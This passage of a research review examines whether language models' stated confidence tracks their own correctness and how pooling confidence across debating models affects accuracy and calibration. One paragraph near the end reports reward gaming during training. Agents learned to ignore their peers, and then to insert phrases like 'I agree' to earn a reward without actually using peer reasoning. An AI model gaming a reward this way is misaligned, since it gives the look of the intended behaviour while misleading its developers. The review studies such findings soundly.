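Testing each model separately cannot distinguish these two cases. Write model A's confidence as *d* + *a* and model B's as *d* + *b*, where *d* is how easy the question looks to both of them. The pair decides by the difference, *a* − *b*, so *d* cancels out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes the related point that lower confidence on questions that seem hard can make a single model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge. Recalibration would not help either, because both models in the first column are already perfectly calibrated.

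### Twenty models and the same questions

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for *a* and *b* in real models. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, for each question and without trying it, what that particular model can do. The judgement must go beyond what other models' confidence would also reveal.

Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of factual, legal, mathematical and coding questions. In the main version of the test, a model predicted whether it could answer a question, yes or no, before trying. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it. They then compared these predictions with the models' results.

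#### One line of difficulty

If all models agree on which questions look harder and differ only in where they stop saying they can answer, a bold model will say yes to every question a cautious one does, plus some harder ones. For example, if the bold model says yes to 80 questions out of 100 and the cautious one to 50, they disagree on 30. The bold model says yes to all 30, and the disagreements reflect only the different cut-offs. If each model had its own sense of what it could do, the cautious one would sometimes say yes where the bold one said no.

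Factor analysis estimates how many such lines it takes to explain the pattern of answers. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting estimated the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden scores behind the yeses and noes after allowing for the different cut-offs. They then split the table of correlations into factors, starting with the one that explains most. On SQuAD, the first factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the second explained far less. MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, also had a leading factor, although three or four factors mattered. The mathematics and coding benchmarks had no simple structure. The statistical assumptions also failed there, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

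A shared confidence line would be fine for a single user if it matched what models can do. The models' results also fall largely along one line, which explains about 68% of the variation on SQuAD. Moran and Whiting gave each question a position on the confidence line and another on the performance line, and correlated the two. They repeated this with only the contentious questions, those on which 10% to 90% of the models said yes and 10% to 90% were right.

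| Benchmark | All questions | Contentious questions only |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (legal tasks) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On SQuAD, confidence accounts for about 35% of the variation in performance across all questions, but only 5% across the contentious ones. Most of the link therefore came from questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. Part of the drop is expected, because cutting off the ends of a scale weakens almost any correlation. In one clear exception, the correlation hardly fell (0.36 to 0.34) when Moran and Whiting asked models that had solved a MATH problem with help whether they could have solved it without help.

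#### Is the surer model more often right?

Moran and Whiting also tested directly whether the difference in confidence between two models predicts which one does better. For each pair, they checked whether A did better than B on questions where A had said yes and B no, and whether B did better where B had said yes and A no. They summarised the result with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is positive if the surer model tends to do better, zero if the difference in confidence is uninformative, and negative if the surer model tends to do worse.

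The average correlation over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MATH. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce these values, but they are too small to be of much use. Most of the correlation comes from differences in overall ability. If A is much better than B and also says yes more often, A will tend to be both more confident and right, even if its confidence doesn't track which questions it gets right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. If one model in a pair is much better, the two models' past accuracy is enough to show which one to follow, without confidence ratings.

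In another comparison, Moran and Whiting kept each model's confidence together with its results but shuffled the questions, comparing A's performance on one question with B's on a different one. Except on MATH, the correlation was clearly higher than in the real data. The models' confidence therefore carries information, but mostly about which questions are hard, and this cancels out when two models answer the same question. The real models are much closer to the first column of the worked example than to the second.

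The signal on MATH arose because models trained in long step-by-step reasoning often solved a problem when Moran and Whiting asked whether they could. It was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, with a median tau of 0.129. Moran and Whiting discount this signal because they want to measure self-knowledge that does not depend on an attempt. That is sensible for their question but too strict for debate, where agents usually answer first and state their confidence afterwards, so a number based on an attempt is as good as any other. However, pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant signal on MATH even with their attempts, and developers would be most likely to build those pairs now.

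The yes-or-no format is a bigger limitation. If A is 95% sure and B is 60% sure, both answer yes and the difference is lost. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models use number scales differently. As a check, they asked one or two typical models per benchmark the same question 20 times and used the share of yeses as a finer measure. The average of all the models' single answers predicted the typical model's success better than this measure in every case but one, where the two were practically equal. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the share of its own yeses had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average of all the models. A group would therefore have learned more about Haiku's chances by polling the other models. This does not rule out that Haiku has private information about itself, because an average of many models' judgements is less noisy than one model's.

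ConfMAD's debates on MMLU partly test whether the confidence a model states after attempting a question indicates that its answer is correct. When Phi-4 was the partner, the agent that was right had the higher recalibrated score somewhat more often than chance. With only two models, however, it is hard to tell whether the scores reflect knowledge of particular questions or a difference in ability between the models.

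### Evidence that models have some self-knowledge

Other research is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that discrimination is generally weak to moderate, but that commercial models beat people at it in some tests, such as predicting American football games. Those tests tended to be small, with fewer than 50 examples.

The best evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from their hidden states, the numbers they compute internally as they process a question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model given the same question. Over all questions, the other model's hidden states usually worked just as well.

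But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a classifier that only detects whether one model will succeed is mostly right about the other too. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons, but on the mathematical ones they had no advantage.

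Those are the questions on which a pair needs help, so this is evidence of individual self-knowledge. The signal is small, though, and Ashuach and colleagues had to train a classifier on answers already known to be right or wrong to extract it. They worked mainly with models of seven to nine billion parameters, although a 32-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results. None of this shows that a model's stated confidence reflects this information.

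Other self-ratings may predict a model's errors better than its stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, their ability and several other things from 1 to 10, with confidence last. Effort and ability generally predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model improved AUROC over confidence by an average of 10.1 points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. These gains are larger than a user should expect, because they come from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Every model presumably gives hard questions high effort ratings, so effort may be another measure of how difficult a question is for models in general.

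Training can change stated confidence much more, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains it for use in debate. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), gives the most detailed account of what a model learns from such training. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics outside the training set, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a number the model stated and the second uses a signal that a trained probe read from the model's internal state. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so a working agent would need the original model alongside the trained one.

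On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. On questions further from it, confidence tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on unfamiliar medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Two models can differ in consistency, so comparing their confidence could settle some of their disagreements correctly. But if one model is consistently wrong and the other is right but less consistent, the pair will follow the wrong one.

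## Thirty pairs of models that pool their confidence

When two models disagree, comparing their confidence is a poor way to tell which one is right. Adding their confidence together may still show how likely the pair is to be right, which helps people decide which answers to check. Elahi and colleagues tested this with 30 pairs of models. Their study is the closest machine counterpart to Bahrami and colleagues' experiments on people.

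### The pairs and their task

Each pair combined two different models from a pool of 14 open models in the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each of five benchmarks had six pairs, some well matched and some not. A few pairs appeared on more than one benchmark, so the 30 pairs include 25 distinct ones.

One benchmark was the college-level part of MMLU. Another, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions about a passage. HatEval involves labelling whether a text contains hate speech, and VAST and EZStance involve labelling a writer's stance on a topic as for, against or neutral. These labelling tasks leave more room for interpretation than exam questions do.

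Each model first answered alone and wrote a short explanation. It then received its partner's answer and explanation, with an instruction to assess the partner's reasoning and give an updated answer. There was only one exchange, so each pair gave four answers to each question, two before the exchange and two after.

Elahi and colleagues measured confidence in each answer in two ways and analysed the two measures separately. The first was the model's own rating from 0 to 10, averaged over three runs. They calculated the second from token probabilities, correcting for the answer's length and for how probable that answer would be if the prompt contained no question.

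A separate formula used both agents' confidence figures to choose the pair's answer and give that answer its own confidence. Neither agent received the other's figure, whereas the people in the human experiments had to weigh each other's confidence themselves. The study therefore tests the arithmetic of pooling and does not show whether agents can use each other's confidence.

### From four answers to one

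The main method, *confidence-gated fusion*, has three steps.

1. Recalibrate. Using questions with known answers, the method fits a curve that turns each agent's raw figures into calibrated probabilities. The curve is a more flexible relative of Platt scaling.

2. Gate. For each agent, the method converts the confidence *c* in its first and revised answers to log-odds, ℓ = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). The revised answer survives only if the log-odds rose by more than a threshold fitted for that agent. Otherwise the agent's first answer comes back.

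3. Fuse. If the two surviving answers are the same, the pair's confidence is σ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), where σ converts log-odds back to a probability. If they differ, the pair gives the surer agent's answer, with confidence σ(|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|).

For example, on a true-or-false question, Agent 1 first answers "true" with 0.80 confidence, then reads Agent 2's explanation and switches to "false" at 0.60. Agent 2 switches from "false" at 0.55 to "true" at 0.70. Without a gate, the two agents would have swapped answers.

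Suppose both thresholds are 0.3. Agent 1's log-odds fell from 1.39 to 0.41, so it returns to its first answer. Agent 2's rose from 0.20 to 0.85, so it keeps its revision. Both agents then answer "true", with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, and their log-odds add up to 2.23, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.90. If Agent 2 had ended on "false" at 0.70 instead, the pair would still answer "true", but the difference between their log-odds, 0.54, would give a confidence of 0.63.

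With two agents, the final answer is either the one they share or the more confident agent's answer. The last step, fusion, only determines the confidence attached to that answer, so any gain in accuracy has to come from the recalibration and the gate.

Elahi and colleagues also tried a variant in which only the less confident agent reads its partner's reasoning when the agents' initial confidences are far apart. When the confidences are close, both agents read each other's reasoning, as in the main method. The same gate then applies, and the results were much the same.

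*Weighted stream voting* has no gate and counts all four answers. Each vote is the answer's log-odds times a fitted weight, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In the example, with every weight at 1, "true" gets 1.39 from Agent 1's first answer and 0.85 from Agent 2's revision, while "false" gets 0.41 and 0.20. "True" wins again, but under this method several weak votes can together outweigh a strong one.

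### Two agents that count as 1.3

Adding log-odds is correct only if the two agents provide independent evidence. To allow for overlap, Elahi and colleagues multiply the sum or difference by a discount *w* between 0 and 1, fitted on the questions with known answers. The median fitted value was 0.65. For confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, the pair's confidence becomes:

| | Treated as independent | With a discount of 0.65 |
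|---|---|---|
| Agents agree | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Agents disagree | 0.63 | 0.59 |

In this example, after the discount, the second agent's support adds almost nothing to the first agent's confidence of 0.80. When two agents agree at 0.80 each, their pooled confidence is 0.86.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out what such a discount implies. A value of 1 is right when the two reports rest on independent evidence, and a value of ½ is right when they repeat the same evidence. The values between fit the algebra of correlated errors. If two equally good agents receive signals whose noise has correlation ρ, the correct discount is

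w = 1/(1 + ρ),

and the pair carries as much information as 2*w* independent agents. A discount of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of 0.54 and to 1.3 agents.

The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases (30 pairs, two kinds of confidence, and the main method or its one-sided variant), so the two agents were almost always partly repeating the same evidence. Elahi and colleagues attribute this to the exchange, in which each agent reads the other's reasoning. The exchange surely contributes, since in the example Agent 2 says "true" only after reading Agent 1's case for it. But models also make the same errors without interacting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a large comparison of model pairs, reports that when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

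The figure of 1.3 is rough because it also reflects other problems. Tammet and colleagues show that the same kind of discount corrects reports that are too extreme, so some of it may make up for imperfect recalibration. The formula also assumes that when two agents disagree, one of them must be right, which holds for true-or-false questions but not for questions with four options. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the correct pooled confidence for agents at 0.80 and 0.70 would be 0.97 when they agree and 0.57 when they disagree. The formula gives 0.90 and 0.63 before any discount, and no single discount corrects both.

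Stronger models' errors may overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better, without discussion. Ten judgements from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were as informative as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were as informative as about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of strong and weak models were nearly unrelated (0.07). Even so, a mixed panel got fewer judgements right by majority vote than the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%), so choosing partners for their independence alone would be a mistake.

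### Better confidence, similar answers

Elahi and colleagues compared each pair with the member that was more accurate on the questions used for fitting. To compute their main measure, AUARC, they discarded the pair's answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. AUARC is about equal to plain accuracy if confidence is uninformative, and higher if wrong answers tend to be discarded first.

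The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The scores below include a final rescaling that every method received.

| Benchmark | AUARC gain, token probabilities | AUARC gain, self-report | Brier score, self-report (single model → pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | +11.0 | +7.6 | 0.149 → 0.133 |
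| VAST | +6.3 | +7.8 | 0.212 → 0.198 |
| EZStance | +4.6 | +2.7 | 0.231 → 0.224 |
| HatEval | +6.3 | +1.4 | 0.241 → 0.234 |
| MMLU | +9.4 | +4.0 | 0.237 → 0.223 |

When confidence came from token probabilities, all 30 pairs beat their more accurate member on AUARC, by a median of 6.1 points. When the models reported their own confidence, 26 of the 30 did, by a median of 4.7 points. These results are weaker evidence than 30 independent comparisons would be, because the same models appear in multiple pairs and all six pairs on a benchmark answer the same questions.

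The comparison also overstates the benefit of pooling, because each pair was compared with its more accurate member, which did not always have the more useful confidence. On BoolQ, Gemma 2-9B scored about 77% but had an AUARC of only 0.47 with token probabilities, meaning that it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Its partner in one pair, Llama 3.1-8B, was slightly less accurate but had an AUARC of 0.82. Because that pair was compared with Gemma, matching Llama would have counted as a gain of 36 points. Pooling would still come out ahead if each pair were compared with whichever member had the better AUARC, but by less. Going by the models' individual scores, the average gain would fall from 11 points to about 4 on BoolQ, from 9 to about 6 on MMLU, and by only one or two points on the other three benchmarks.

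The improvements in Brier score are consistent but small. On HatEval, the models were right roughly 60% of the time. A system that reported 60% confidence in every answer would score 0.24, and the pooled confidence scored 0.234.

When Elahi and colleagues applied the discount, the expected calibration error of confidence-gated fusion, averaged over the benchmarks, fell from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with self-reports. The discount barely changed the ranking, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same number keeps them in the same order.

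Plain debate had an even lower calibration error, about 0.03, because it passes on one agent's recalibrated confidence unchanged. Fusion did better than debate on the Brier score (0.206 against 0.221 with token probabilities), which also reflects how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

The answers themselves changed much less. Elahi and colleagues scored them with weighted F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases for each label and can be read much like accuracy. The table shows each method's change, in points, from the more accurate single model. For methods that use confidence, it gives the results with self-reported confidence.

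| Method | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on every question | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only after disagreement | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Confidence-gated fusion | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Weighted stream voting | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| ConfMAD's selection rule | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
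| DebUnc's vote, with two agents | −20.3 | −11.7 | −10.9 | −4.0 | +2.4 |

Debating every question lowered scores by 3 to 8 points on four benchmarks and raised them on MMLU, where each question has one clearly correct answer. Both pooling methods avoided the large losses and scored close to the single model or modestly above it. Agents can avoid most of those losses without using confidence, though. Letting them debate only when their first answers differed gained an average of 1.0 points across the five benchmarks, compared with 1.2 for confidence-gated fusion.

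It makes sense that confidence improved more than the answers did. When the agents disagree, the formula uses the difference between their log-odds, which cancels out the difficulty they both detect in the question. When they agree, it uses the sum, which keeps this information about difficulty, and that is very useful for deciding whether to trust their answer. The sum also counts the shared difficulty twice, which again shows why a discount is needed.

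Weighted stream voting was the more erratic of the two methods. On MMLU it had by far the largest AUARC gains (15.2 points with token probabilities and 12.5 with self-reports), perhaps because the revised answers there were worth including in the vote. With self-reports it did worse than the single model on both stance benchmarks. Its calibration error before the final rescaling averaged about 0.20, roughly twice that of undiscounted fusion.

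### ConfMAD and DebUnc, without their main ingredient

Elahi and colleagues call the last two rows of the table adapted controls, though they look like failed replications of two earlier systems. The team had already run the debates without giving any agent confidence figures, so it could test only how each earlier system picks its final answer.

For ConfMAD, that meant taking the answer of whichever agent was more confident after the exchange. The result was within a point of plain debate on every benchmark, so choosing by confidence at the end did not recover the accuracy lost in the debate. This is only weak evidence about ConfMAD itself, because its agents read each other's recalibrated scores as they argue. Those scores improved the agents' own answers on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, as they had on MMLU. Lin and Hooi found that Llama's final answers on BBH were right 75.1%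 of the time with recalibrated scores from token probabilities and 69.3% without scores.

DebUnc's majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two agents, so Elahi and colleagues settled each one with a coin flip. They attribute the heavy losses to those flips, but a coin flip only gives the average of the two agents' accuracy. On BoolQ, that average fell 20 points below the single model while the better agent fell only 5, so the other agent must have ended roughly 30 points behind its partner. The agents in each BoolQ pair had started within seven points of each other. The exchange itself therefore seems to have made one agent much less accurate in at least some of the pairs, and the majority vote could not correct for this because it ignores confidence.

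Even a faithful retest of DebUnc would have had only a small effect to reproduce. When Yoffe and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B with Llama-3-8B, the best version that used real uncertainty estimates was right 64% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary debate.

### How much the conversation adds

Elahi and colleagues tested which steps of their method matter and concluded that gating and fusion are both needed. Their results support this much more strongly for fusion than for gating.

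| Alternative | Full method's median AUARC lead, token probabilities | Full method's median AUARC lead, self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, then take the surer agent's answer and confidence | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Weighted vote on the first answers | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Fuse the first answers, with no debate or gate | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The method loses two to four points without fusion. With the same thresholds, it still gives exactly the same answers as the full method, so the loss comes from the confidence figure alone. The surer agent's confidence does not reflect whether its partner agreed, and agreement is informative.

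The method works almost as well without the exchange and the gate. With token probabilities, the difference was small enough to be chance. With self-reports, the full method did better in 24 of 30 pairs, and the difference was statistically reliable but only half a point. Two models that answer separately, without seeing each other's output, therefore provide nearly all of the improvement in ranking. A developer who wants better confidence estimates could skip the debate and avoid running both models a second time. The gate is still useful for developers who want the debate anyway, because it can undo harmful revisions.

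Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found large benefits from pooling forecasts without any exchange between models. For 1,121 pairs of models, they combined the two models' probability forecasts of real events, such as election results and price movements. Adding the two forecasts' log-odds with weights fitted on past questions gave a Brier score at least as good as both members' in 91% of pairs. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights did so in 61%. Fitted weights can also correct a forecaster's over- or underconfidence, but Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating individual forecasters does not generally explain the gains.

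That looks like a much clearer win over the better member than Elahi and colleagues' pairs had in F1, but a forecaster's answer is a probability, so a method that improves probabilities will look more impressive in forecasting than on a test that counts correct choices. Other work on question answering also found that pooling improved probabilities more than accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that, on MMLU-Pro, a weighted group of three models had the best Brier score, while the strongest single model was slightly more accurate. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), the best member of a council of models was right 74.4% of the time and the best pooling rule 75.1%, a statistical tie, but the rule's calibration error was 0.016 compared with the member's 0.067. That rule ignored the members' stated confidence.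 A vote weighted by stated confidence was right 73.2% of the time, no better than an unweighted one.

### The cost of fitting the rule

Confidence-gated fusion needs questions with known answers to recalibrate the agents and to set the thresholds and the discount. Elahi and colleagues used 195 such questions for MMLU and between about 1,000 and 2,400 for each of the other benchmarks. The human pairs in Bahrami and colleagues' study needed no known answers. A company that sorts thousands of similar messages a day could label a sample and fit the rule to it, but an agent that faces a new kind of problem every hour may have no labeled examples to use.

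Weights can also come from unlabelled answers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a statistical model infers each language model's reliability from the pattern of all the models' answers. The resulting group was right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points more than its best member, but its average confidence was 99.1%. The models shared more wrong answers than independent models would, and without known answers the method's overconfidence could not be measured.

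This kind of overcounting gets worse as a group grows, and Elahi and colleagues tested only pairs. They suggest that the fusion formula could extend to three agents by adding a third log-odds term, but the discount would also have to change. Suppose ten agents each give the same answer with 70% confidence, and the correlation between any two is the 0.54 implied by a discount of 0.65. Treating them as independent would give a combined confidence of 99.98%, and applying the discount fitted on pairs would still give 99.6%. The correct figure is 81%, which requires a discount of 0.17.

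## Five copies of one model, debating with and without confidence

Elahi and colleagues used a formula to combine the agents' confidence, outside the agents' conversation. In a debate, the agents have to decide how much weight to give a peer's answer. The simplest case to study is a debate among copies of one model, because no copy is better than the others, so the group cannot gain by following its strongest member.

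*Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, contains a mathematical model in which plain debate gives a group of copies of one language model no benefit on average. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues weight each answer in that mathematical model by the agent's confidence, which can make debate beneficial on average. They also train two small language models to debate this way.

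### A debate as a running count

In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent holds a count for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. Suppose a question has two options, and each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent then has a 3/5 chance of answering correctly, which Choi and colleagues call its belief in the right answer.

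In each round, all the agents answer at once. Every agent then adds one to its count for each answer it hears, including its own. If three agents answer correctly and two don't, the counts go from (3, 2) to (6, 4), and the belief stays at 0.6. Other draws change it:

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
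| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 0.3 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 0.6. The same happens with any starting counts. Let *S* be the total of an agent's counts, *p* its belief and *N* the number of agents. The agent starts with a count of *Sp* for the right answer, and on average *Np* of the answers it hears are right, so its expected new belief is

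(Sp + Np)/(S + N) = p.

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. *Debate or Vote* proves that each agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, so more rounds of debate do not change its expected value.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. The question has a fixed set of possible answers, and all agents answer simultaneously. Each agent uses only the number of peers that gave each answer, so an answer with a careful proof counts the same as a guess. Finally, an agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. Identical agents that all hear one another satisfy this last assumption. Three agents in a line can violate it after one round, because the middle agent hears more answers than the two at the ends.

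Even when agents differ in ability, the group's average belief is still a martingale if all agents hear one another and their counts have equal totals, while the members' beliefs move towards each other. Lin and Hooi's debates without confidence scores roughly fit this pattern. Llama lost more than five points on MMLU, but the two models' average fell by only about one point.

### From one agent's belief to the group's vote

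The theorem is about a single agent's chance of being right, but most debates end in a vote. In the example, a vote on the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The agents now have the same updated counts, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and combining their answers helps less. The chance that all five are wrong rises from 1.0% to 1.9%.

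*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real debates among three agents. Debate did little better than a vote on the agents' first answers, and it increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer.

When most agents start out wrong, debate instead makes the vote more accurate. With starting counts of (2, 3), meaning two agents right and three wrong, a vote on the first answers is right 31.7% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 33.3% of the time. Debate can therefore beat voting on hard questions without contradicting the theorem.

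Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on seven test sets, using five copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting clearly does best here, but the results fit the theorem less well than the paper suggests, because debate sometimes lowered accuracy instead of leaving it unchanged. The paper's evidence for a martingale is that the agents' average accuracy stays nearly flat from round 1 to round 5. That is true for Qwen on professional medicine (80.2% in both rounds), but on formal logic the average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves also seem to leave out the first exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81.4% alone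 and only 54.0% in round 1, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the measured differences may come from how a script extracts the agents' answers. With Choi and colleagues' method, in which every agent puts its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With the script from Du and colleagues' original debate study, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. This weakens the early evidence that debate beats voting on word problems.

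The differences were smaller with larger models. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, one round of debate scored within one percentage point of the vote on all four test sets. Some of these scores were already close to 100%, so debate had little room to improve them.

Choi and colleagues also tried to push the agents towards the right answer. When they used the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 71% with plain debate to 83%. Two rules that used the previous round's majority instead of the key raised it to 75% and 76%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

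### Weighting each answer by confidence

In Zhu and colleagues' version of the model, an agent adds each peer's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, instead of adding one. Take the same draw of three right answers and two wrong ones, with starting counts of (3, 2). If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the counts become

3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 and 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.0,

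so the belief rises from 0.6 to 5.4/8.4, or 0.64. If the confidences are the other way round, the counts become 4.5 and 3.6 and the belief falls to 0.56. This is one draw chosen as an illustration, but averaging over all possible draws gives the same two figures after rounding.

Zhu and colleagues prove that confidence-weighted debate is a *submartingale*, a sequence whose expected next value is at least as high as its current one. Their theorem assumes, as before, that the agents are identical and all hear one another. It also assumes that confidence tracks correctness, meaning that the share of total confidence that goes to right answers is, on average, at least the share of answers that are right. The theorem does not show that language models meet this condition.

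The condition requires right answers to a question to come with more confidence than wrong answers to that same question. If confidence reflects only how hard a question is, as it mostly did in Moran and Whiting's tests, all answers to any one question have equal weight and the belief is a martingale again.

Untrained models would gain little even if they met the condition. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports average confidences that differ by only about two points between right and wrong answers. With those averages and starting counts of (3, 1), one round would raise an agent's expected belief from 0.750 to 0.752.

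The theorem also needs a slightly stronger assumption than the paper gives, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Suppose right answers have a confidence of 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while wrong answers always have 0.5. Right answers then have the higher average, 0.505, so the paper's condition holds. But with five agents and counts of (3, 2), the expected belief falls to about 0.596, because each additional unit of an agent's confidence moves the belief less than the one before. The result holds if, for every confidence level, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it.

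Zhu and colleagues conclude that confidence-weighted debate can do better than a plain vote. But the confidence could go straight into the vote, without any debate. The counting model gives these results for five agents with counts of (3, 2), when right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5:

| Method | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Plain vote on the first answers | 68.3% |
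| One round of plain debate, then a plain vote | 66.7% |
| One round of confidence-weighted debate, then a plain vote | 73.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote on the first answers | 91.3% |

The last figure is so high because confidence in this example separates right from wrong answers perfectly. No real model's confidence does that, but the comparison shows why an experiment on confidence in debate should include a confidence-weighted vote, which Zhu and colleagues' experiment lacks.

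### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues ran five-round debates among five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In round 1, the agents answered independently. In each later round, every agent read the others' reasoning, answers and confidence scores from 0 to 10, then revised its own. A plain vote on the final answers decided the result.

They trained the models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To teach calibrated confidence, they rewarded a response with log(*w*) if its answer was right and log(1 − *w*) if it was wrong, where *w* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Confident mistakes get the lowest rewards. At *w* = 0.9, the reward is −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one. A model that is right on 70% of a certain kind of question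 gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.7 on those questions.

The first training attempt failed because the questions were too easy. Many responses were right with full confidence and earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. Training worked with harder questions, which the model answered correctly about half the time. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama, and expected calibration error fell to about 0.15 and 0.17. These figures are calculated across many different questions, so they don't show whether confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which is what the theorem requires.

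Another stage trained the agents to use their peers' confidence. The reward combined the correctness of the revised answer with the calibration of its confidence. The agents soon took the shortcut of ignoring their peers and writing only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". This brought back responses that mention other agents, but an agent can write "I agree" without having used anything its peer wrote.

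The paper's example of a debate does not fit the counting model. The agents were asked for the phase of a moon that sets at noon, which is the third quarter. The agent and one peer had answered "full", each with confidence 3. Two peers had answered "waning crescent", with confidences 2 and 3, and one had answered "third quarter", with confidence 2. The agent switched to "third quarter" with confidence 8, citing that peer's reasoning. That answer had fewer supporters than either alternative and a lower total confidence, at 2 compared with 6 for "full" and 5 for "waning crescent".

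### Diverse first answers

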